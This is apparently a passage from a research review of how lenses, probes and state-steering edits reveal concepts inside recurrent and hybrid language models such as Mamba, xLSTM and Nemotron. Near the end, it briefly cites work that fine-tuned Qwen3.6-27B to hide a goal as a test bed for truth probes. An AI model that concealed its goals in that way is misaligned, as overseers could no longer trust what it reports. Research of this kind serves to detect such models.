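The comparison between the two methods is less conclusive because their edits differ in size. Exchange hardly changes a state that has similar amounts of both words. Steering still changes such a state, and because its pushes are all towards the new word, they can build up as the state carries them from token to token. When Wang and Reid held steering to a small fixed size, it succeeded in only 49 of the 335 trials, although the new word moved up in 332. They didn't compare the two methods at equal size, so the result of 258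 against 1 doesn't show that steering would do better for the same amount of change.

An older version of the edit helps isolate the effect of the sign. It uses $(a \cdot s)\,d$ without the absolute value, so for any given state it is the same size as the sign-guarded edit, but it points away from the new word whenever $a \cdot s$ is negative. This version never succeeded on Mamba-2's state. The edit therefore needs a consistent direction, though this may be partly because edits in the same direction add up instead of cancelling.

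An injected word can also persist in the state long enough to affect a later answer. In another test, Wang and Reid added a word's direction to the state while the model read a question about whether someone had planted a thought in its activations. They then supplied the start of an answer and had the model fill in the word. Mamba-3 ranked the planted word first in 49 of 101 trials, Mamba-2 in only 4 of 99, and Mamba-1 in none. The injections were eight times the average size of the activation, so the Mamba-3 result is little evidence of how the model uses the ordinary contents of its state.

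### Saying a concept and reasoning with it

These edits show that a lens direction can make the model output a word, which is close to what the lens was built to find. An edit would be more informative if it changed an answer that depends on the edited concept. For example, if a question about a language depends on the unstated intermediate step "Brazil", editing that step to "Mexico" should change the answer from "Portuguese" to "Spanish".

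Wang and Reid used 90 such two-step questions. The table gives the results of editing both the residual stream and the state, or only the residual stream in Pythia.

| Model | Correct before the edit | New answer after exchange | New answer after steering | Edited concept itself after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 20 | 6 | 4 | 55 |
| Mamba-2 | 25 | 7 | 6 | 37 |
| Mamba-3 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 74 |
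| Pythia | 19 | 5 | 2 | 72 |

Neither method produced the right new answer often. After exchange, the model usually gave the same first token as before, while after steering it often output the edited concept itself. When the experimenters changed Einstein to Newton in a question about a first name, all the recurrent models answered "Newton" instead of "Isaac". Steering the model strongly towards saying a word may interfere with the computation that would have used it.

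Sign-guarded steering worked best when it edited only Mamba-3's state, which gave the new answer in 16 of 90 trials. One of these already counted as a success before the edit, as did one trial in each random control. Also steering the residual stream reduced the successes to zero, and in 11 of the 16 trials the model output the edited concept instead. For example, in a question about an animal's nose, changing "elephant" to "snake" in the state alone produced the required "tongue", but changing it in both the state and the residual stream produced "snake". On the other two models, editing the state alone gave only one or two successes, though the edits to Mamba-1 covered just 12 of the 33 middle blocks.

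The edit worked better than its score of 16 out of 90 suggests, since Mamba-3 answered only 27 of the original questions correctly and may not have known many of the new answers. The older signed edit, applied with the readout-only version of the state lens, reached 19 of 90. In a separate run with different prompts and scoring, it redirected the answers to 14 of the 29 questions that Mamba-3 had originally answered correctly. This is the strongest evidence so far that a recurrent model reasons with a concept that can be read from its state with the lens, but it comes from one model and one form of edit.

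Larger transformers do much better. Gurnee and colleagues got the new answer by exchange in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports that the signed edit succeeded in 47 of 90 trials on Qwen3.6-27B. Pythia, a transformer the same size as the larger Mamba models, does as badly as they do, so the low success rates are probably due more to the models' limited ability than to recurrence.

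### Heads with the same signature

Researchers also use probes to decide which parts of a network perform a computation. They look for units with a characteristic pattern of activity and assume that those units perform the computation. Two versions of a study of Mamba show how this assumption can be wrong.

The study examines the step size $\Delta$, which sets how strongly a token overwrites the state. Some heads take unusually large steps at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the marker that opens a text. The study calls this the state sink, after the attention sink in transformers, where the first token receives disproportionate attention. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) used a different measure and found a related effect in Falcon-Mamba-7B.

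*Detection vs. Execution* (Jiang, 2026) divided Mamba-2's boundary heads into two groups. Of the kinds of token tested, "specialists" respond only to the opening marker, while "dual" heads respond to two kinds, such as the marker and newlines. Jiang concluded that the specialists carry out the computation and the dual heads mainly detect boundaries. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) then added controls and reached a more cautious conclusion.

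Mamba-2 2.7B has 5,120 heads, of which 254 are specialists and 1,810 are dual. Jiang and Zhang silenced each group's output and measured how much more this raised the next-token loss than silencing the same number of random heads. A difference of 1.84 nats means the correct token's probability is about six times lower.

| Heads silenced | First eight tokens: WikiText | First eight tokens: Pile | Newlines: WikiText | Newlines: Pile |
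|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | +1.84 | +2.26 | +7.42 | +1.57 |
| Dual heads | +1.14 | +1.00 | −5.79 | +0.53 |

Silencing the dual heads clearly has a different effect from silencing random heads, most of all on newlines in WikiText, where it did much less harm. This difference is hardly visible in the heads' activity. The dual heads respond to opening markers and newlines in nearly the same way (cosine 0.89), but so do random heads from similar depths (0.86).

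Mamba-2 found a fact in a text of 1,024 tokens in all 30 trials, but failed all 30 when Jiang and Zhang silenced the specialist heads. It still succeeded in every trial when they silenced an equal number of other heads with large step-size signals. Other heads matter too. Silencing another set of 254 heads, selected for the highest activation, did at least as much damage to the predictions after the opening marker, though this set shares only 13 heads with the specialists. Each set still had an effect on newlines when Jiang and Zhang left out the 13 shared heads.

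The specialお heads' importance also doesn't come from the signal that identifies them. When Jiang and Zhang overrode the input-dependent part of the step size, the loss changed by at most 0.16 nats. Silencing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats across the two larger Mamba-2 models. The override left each head with a default step size, so it doesn't show that the heads could work without any step size.

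In Mamba-1, where every channel has its own step size, the channels the probe selects match the important ones more closely. Jiang and Zhang suspect that sharing one step size across a head's channels distributes the computation over overlapping groups of heads in Mamba-2, but the two models differ in other ways too. They recommend checking any group of heads found with one probe by finding a second group with a different kind of probe, then silencing the heads that appear in only one group. If the heads unique to each group still matter, the first probe found only part of the mechanism.

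## Do the findings extend to xLSTM and to models that mix recurrence with attention?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Mamba and RWKV. No published study appears to have applied a logit lens, a tuned lens or a linear probe to an xLSTM language model. *AxLSTMs* (2024) used mLSTM blocks to learn representations of audio. Researchers often evaluate such representations by training a classifier on them, which is a kind of probe, but we couldn't use its score to learn how a language model predicts its next token. The claims below about xLSTM are therefore predictions based on the design of one large model and on results from other recurrent models.

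### What the design of xLSTM 7B suggests

Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM 7B*, describe a model with 32 blocks. Each block contains a recurrent layer followed by a feed-forward network, and both add their output to the residual stream:

$$z = h + \text{mLSTM}(\text{Norm}(h)), \qquad h' = z + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(z))$$

Belrose and colleagues say that the logit lens and the tuned lens were both designed primarily for this pre-norm arrangement. The model resembles RWKV-4 more than Mamba in having untied embeddings and a separate feed-forward network. Its early layers should therefore seldom return the input word, and its tuned lens should have a lower loss at those layers than Mamba's.

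A first check is to count how often the top word at each block is the word the model just read. This needs little new code, because the version of the model described in Hugging Face's *xLSTM* documentation outputs the residual vector after every block. DCLM-7B is a good transformer for comparison because it is about the same size and was trained mostly on the same text collection.

An earlier xLSTM design, which like Mamba has no separate feed-forward network, could also help explain Mamba's slow start. Beck and colleagues trained the old and new designs at three sizes, and at 1.4 billion parameters their perplexities were close, at 12.46 and 12.68. If the old design's tuned lens kept returning the input for longer than the new one's, the missing feed-forward network would be a likely cause. The test wouldn't be conclusive, because the designs also differ in other ways, such as the old one's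 short convolution.

Other features lead to more specific predictions:

| Feature of xLSTM 7B | Closest existing result | Prediction | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream like Mamba's | Truth probes work about as well on Mamba as on a transformer | They also work on xLSTM | Fine-tune it to answer as Alice and Bob, then probe |
| No short convolution | Mamba-130M's convolution delays storage of "Harry Potter" by one token | No such delay | Probe the state at the token itself and at the next one |
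| Forget gate set by the input | Mamba-2's state keeps "Seattle" readable while the residual stream doesn't | The state holds words that the residual lenses miss | Run the six families of hidden steps |
| Keys of 256 numbers | With 16 random keys of 64 numbers, interference is 0.48 times the wanted value | It falls to 0.24, so lookups are cleaner | Probe for stored pairs as their number grows |

Beck and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter versions with 4, 8, 16 and 32 heads. The largest state is eight times the size of the smallest, yet their perplexities are all between 9.52 and 9.58. Probes on these versions could show whether a larger state makes facts easier to decode. Comparing Mamba-1 with Mamba-2 can't show this, because they differ in much more than the size of their state.

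### A cap on the output scores

xLSTM 7B limits its final scores to between −30 and 30. It replaces each score $z$ with

$$30 \tanh(z/30)$$

The cap never changes the ranking of the words, so it has no effect on a lens's top word or recovery score, but it does change the probabilities. Suppose two words have scores of 20 and 17 before the cap, and 17.5 and 15.4 after it. If these were the only two words, the first would have a probability of 95% before the cap and 89% after. A lens that left out the cap would therefore give different probabilities from the model's even at the last block, where the divergence should be zero.

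Including the cap lowers the measured loss of a lens that is confidently wrong. In the earlier example of a tied model, the input word scored about 51 and the loss on the true next word was more than 70 bits. With the cap, the score falls to 28 and the loss to about 40 bits. Early-layer losses could therefore be lower in xLSTM than in Mamba just because of the cap. A fair comparison would apply the same cap to both models or use only the ranks of words. The Jacobian lens and the state lens can be fitted as usual, since their target is the final residual vector, which the model computes before the cap.

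### The changing scale of xLSTM's state

The state needs more care. xLSTM's input gate is an exponential, so its values can become very large. To keep the numbers manageable, the software tracks a value $m_t$ for each head and stores the state divided by $e^{m_t}$:

$$\hat S_t = e^{-m_t} S_t, \qquad m_t = \max\big(\log \sigma(\tilde f_t) + m_{t-1},\; \tilde i_t\big)$$

Here $\tilde f_t$ and $\tilde i_t$ are the inputs to the forget gate and the input gate. The software stores the normaliser $n_t$ in the same units, so $m_t$ cancels when the model divides one by the other, but not when a probe reads $\hat S_t$ directly.

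Suppose the model stores the same fact while reading two texts, and in one of them it then stores something else so strongly that $m_t$ rises by 5. In that text, the stored numbers for the fact become $e^5$, or about 148, times smaller. If the keys for the two stored items don't overlap and the forget gate stays near 1, the model still retrieves the same value, but the signal available to a linear probe is 148 times weaker. The model caps both gate inputs at ±15, which in principle still allows the scale to vary by a factor of $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion.

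Multiplying the stored state by $e^{m_t}$ restores common units. Another option is to probe what the model reads from the state. After dividing by the normaliser, xLSTM 7B rescales each head's readout to a standard size, which removes almost all information about its overall strength unless the readout is very weak. The rescaling adds a constant of $10^{-6}$ under a square root, so a readout with a typical value of 0.001 reaches only 71% of the standard size, and one of 0.0001 only 10%. A probe on the rescaled readout receives the same information as the rest of the block, but it covers only what the current query retrieves.

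**The rescaling could also weaken the state lens.** The lens multiplies a derivative by the state. Doubling a head's state leaves its rescaled readout unchanged, so the derivative in the direction of the state is zero. If the readout-only version used the derivative from the same text it was reading, the result would be zero for every head.

Averaging over other texts prevents an exact cancellation. The state lens also works well on Mamba-2, which rescales its readout too, across all heads together. The lens will therefore probably work on xLSTM, but this is less certain than the predictions about the residual stream. A useful test would compare the standard lens with one that starts from the rescaled readout.

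### Nemotron-3.5

Many of the largest models with recurrent layers are hybrids. *Taylor-Calibrate* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists Jamba, Falcon-H1, Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 among the open hybrids. Besides the residual stream and the recurrent state, a hybrid has an attention cache, which stores the keys and values from its attention layers for every earlier token.

Wang and Reid tested NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Of its 52 blocks, 23 are Mamba-2 blocks, and the others contain attention or feed-forward networks. The table compares it with Mamba-2 2.7B.

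| Measurement | Mamba-2 | Nemotron-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Families on which the residual Jacobian lens beats the logit lens | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Families on which adding the state improves the residual Jacobian lens | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| List words readable from the state | 6.7 | 3.1 |
| Word planted in the state, then named first | 4 of 99 | 93 of 99 |
| New word in the top five after steering the state | 258 of 335 | 489 of 621 |
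| New two-step answer after steering the state | 2 of 90 | 5 of 90 |
| New two-step answer after the older signed edit to the residual stream | 1 of 90 | 31 of 90 |

Adding the state helped on four families in Nemotron, but this is weak evidence by itself, because adding a *scrambled* state in Mamba-2 also raised the score on four families. In the Mamba-2 test, however, Wang and Reid first scaled the two readouts to equal length. Nemotron still needs a scrambled-state control.

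Nemotron has 23 blocks. When Wang and Reid read only that many of Mamba-2's blocks, Mamba-2's word count was 3.1, the same as Nemotron's. The count therefore doesn't show that Nemotron's state holds less than Mamba-2's.

Steering the state put the new word in Nemotron's top five in 79% of trials and in first place in 45%, but it changed only 5 of 90 answers that depended on the edited word, barely more than the 2, 0 and 0 changed by random directions. The older signed edit produced 31 new answers when applied to the residual stream, none when applied to the state, and 31 when applied to both. This comparison is uneven because the state edits covered only 12 blocks, while the residual stream edits covered 27. Even so, Nemotron's two-step reasoning seems to depend much more on concepts in the residual stream than on those in the state.

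Wang and Reid describe their combined readout of Nemotron as incomplete because it doesn't include the attention cache. If the model stored "Seattle" in the cache and retrieved it only at the end of the question, both lenses could miss it until then. In principle, the same construction could give a lens for the cache by averaging the derivative of the final residual stream with respect to a stored value vector.

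### What attention and recurrence each contribute

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied this division of labour directly in two smaller hybrids. Qwen3.5-4B has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, while Falcon-H1-3B runs attention and Mamba side by side in each block. After each model read a context, the researchers erased either its attention cache or its recurrent state, then asked it a question.

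With only the cache, the models kept 64–98% of their normal accuracy at looking up a value in a small dictionary or an item in a list. With only the state, they never succeeded, even with very short lists. When instructed to answer in a particular language, however, they kept 70–80% of their normal performance with only the state and about 1% with only the cache. With only the cache, a model told to answer in French could name French as the requested language but still replied in English.

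Erasing half of a model's memory creates a situation that didn't occur in training, so some of these failures could be side effects. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one context with the state from another. Each context had its own dictionary and language instruction. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the context that supplied the cache, in the language requested in the context that supplied the state.

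The state retained something closer to a general impression of the context. Models with only the state often classified "sleep" as part of a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream". They also classified "sunlight" as present after "sunflower" and "moonlight" had appeared, but rarely when only "sun" or only "light" had appeared.

The word-list counts in a hybrid could likewise reflect the list's general theme instead of its individual words. Related words that were not on the list, like "sleep" in this test, would make a good control.

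The state may still contain the exact items that the model fails to retrieve, since a model that can always use attention may never learn to look them up there. Afendulev and colleagues limit their claim to what each store contributes to the output, and leave probing its contents to future work. A linear probe for the value stored under a known key would help settle whether the items are there. If the probe recovered a value that the model couldn't retrieve, the value would be in the state.

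Nemotron's success at naming planted words is consistent with these results. The experimenters planted a single word at very high strength, so the model didn't have to distinguish it from other stored items.

### A flat logit lens in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, applied both lenses to another hybrid, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as it reasoned through small mazes. *Architectural Comparison*, a user's post on the model's Hugging Face page, describes the model as ten groups of layers, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent layer that combines the delta rule with decay.

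At each layer, Dimofte and colleagues summed the probabilities that a lens gave to 643 vocabulary items related to direction, such as "left", and averaged the logarithm of that sum over the text. With the logit lens, this average was flat in Qwen from layer 0 to layer 33 of 40, but it peaked at layer 13 in GPT-OSS-20B, a transformer. With the Jacobian lens, Qwen's average peaked at layer 27.

Linear probes confirmed that the flat stretch contained information about direction. They predicted which of four moves the model would choose if it had to stop reasoning and answer immediately. On the tokens where the Jacobian lens gave direction words the most probability, the probes' accuracy was highest at layer 27, at 51%, compared with 25% for guessing. The lens's own predictions were right only 33% of the time, so it was more useful for finding where to probe than for reading the answer.

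The logit lens still helped choose tokens within that layer. A linear probe trained on random tokens scored 42% on the tokens the logit lens selected, 43% on those the Jacobian lens selected and 35% on random ones. A flat average across layers therefore doesn't mean the logit lens carries no information.

The recurrent layers may not explain the flat profile, because GPT-OSS-20B differs from Qwen in many other ways. Dimofte and colleagues also fitted Qwen's Jacobian lens at only nine of the attention layers, so they couldn't see whether the readout changes between attention and recurrent layers. Fitting it at all 40 layers would show this. The better lens also differed between the two hybrids. The Jacobian lens gave the more informative profile in Qwen but did worse than the logit lens on five of six families in Nemotron, although the tests were quite different.

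### A "transformer" with a recurrent state

Wang and Reid use the related Qwen3.6-27B as one of two transformer references, and state that it has only a residual stream to read. However, NVIDIA (2026) describes the architecture as "Hybrid Attention (Gated DeltaNet and Gated Attention)" in the model card for its compressed version. The model therefore has a recurrent state, which Wang and Reid's comparison doesn't include.

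The word-list experiment is affected most. The residual counts for the last four models below are calculated from the ranges that Wang and Reid report.

| Model | Type | Words readable from the residual stream | Words readable from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | transformer | 2.1 | has none |
| Qwen3.6-27B | hybrid | 0.7 | not measured |
| Nemotron-3.5 | hybrid | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | recurrent | 0.8 | 7.5 |
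| Mamba-2 2.7B | recurrent | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | recurrent | 1.0 | 5.9 |

Wang and Reid note that every state count exceeds the residual counts of both Qwen and Pythia. For Qwen, this compares the states of four models with the residual stream of a fifth, whose own state might have just as high a count. Pythia, the only real transformer of the six, has the highest residual count, but one small transformer isn't enough to establish a pattern.

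The planted-word test has the same problem. Qwen3.6-27B named none of the 101 words planted in its residual stream. Nemotron also named none of the words planted in its residual stream, but it named 93 of the 99 planted in its state. No one has reported the test on Qwen's state.

In Qwen3.6-27B, a large hybrid, the signed edit changed 47 of 90 two-step answers, so word directions in the residual stream can redirect its reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the same model to hide a goal, which extends the evidence on truth probes in hybrids beyond the Nemotron-3 family.

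Reading Qwen's missing state should be possible with the existing method. In the form that Zhou and colleagues give, Gated DeltaNet updates its state by

$$S_t = a_t\,(S_{t-1} - \beta_t S_{t-1} k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

where $a_t$ is the decay and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the new value replaces the old one. The layer computes $a_t$, $\beta_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ from the residual stream, so the update is linear in the old state, and Wang and Reid's backward calculation still applies. Gated DeltaNet rescales its readout much as xLSTM does, so a state lens for Qwen would also be an early test of whether that rescaling causes trouble.
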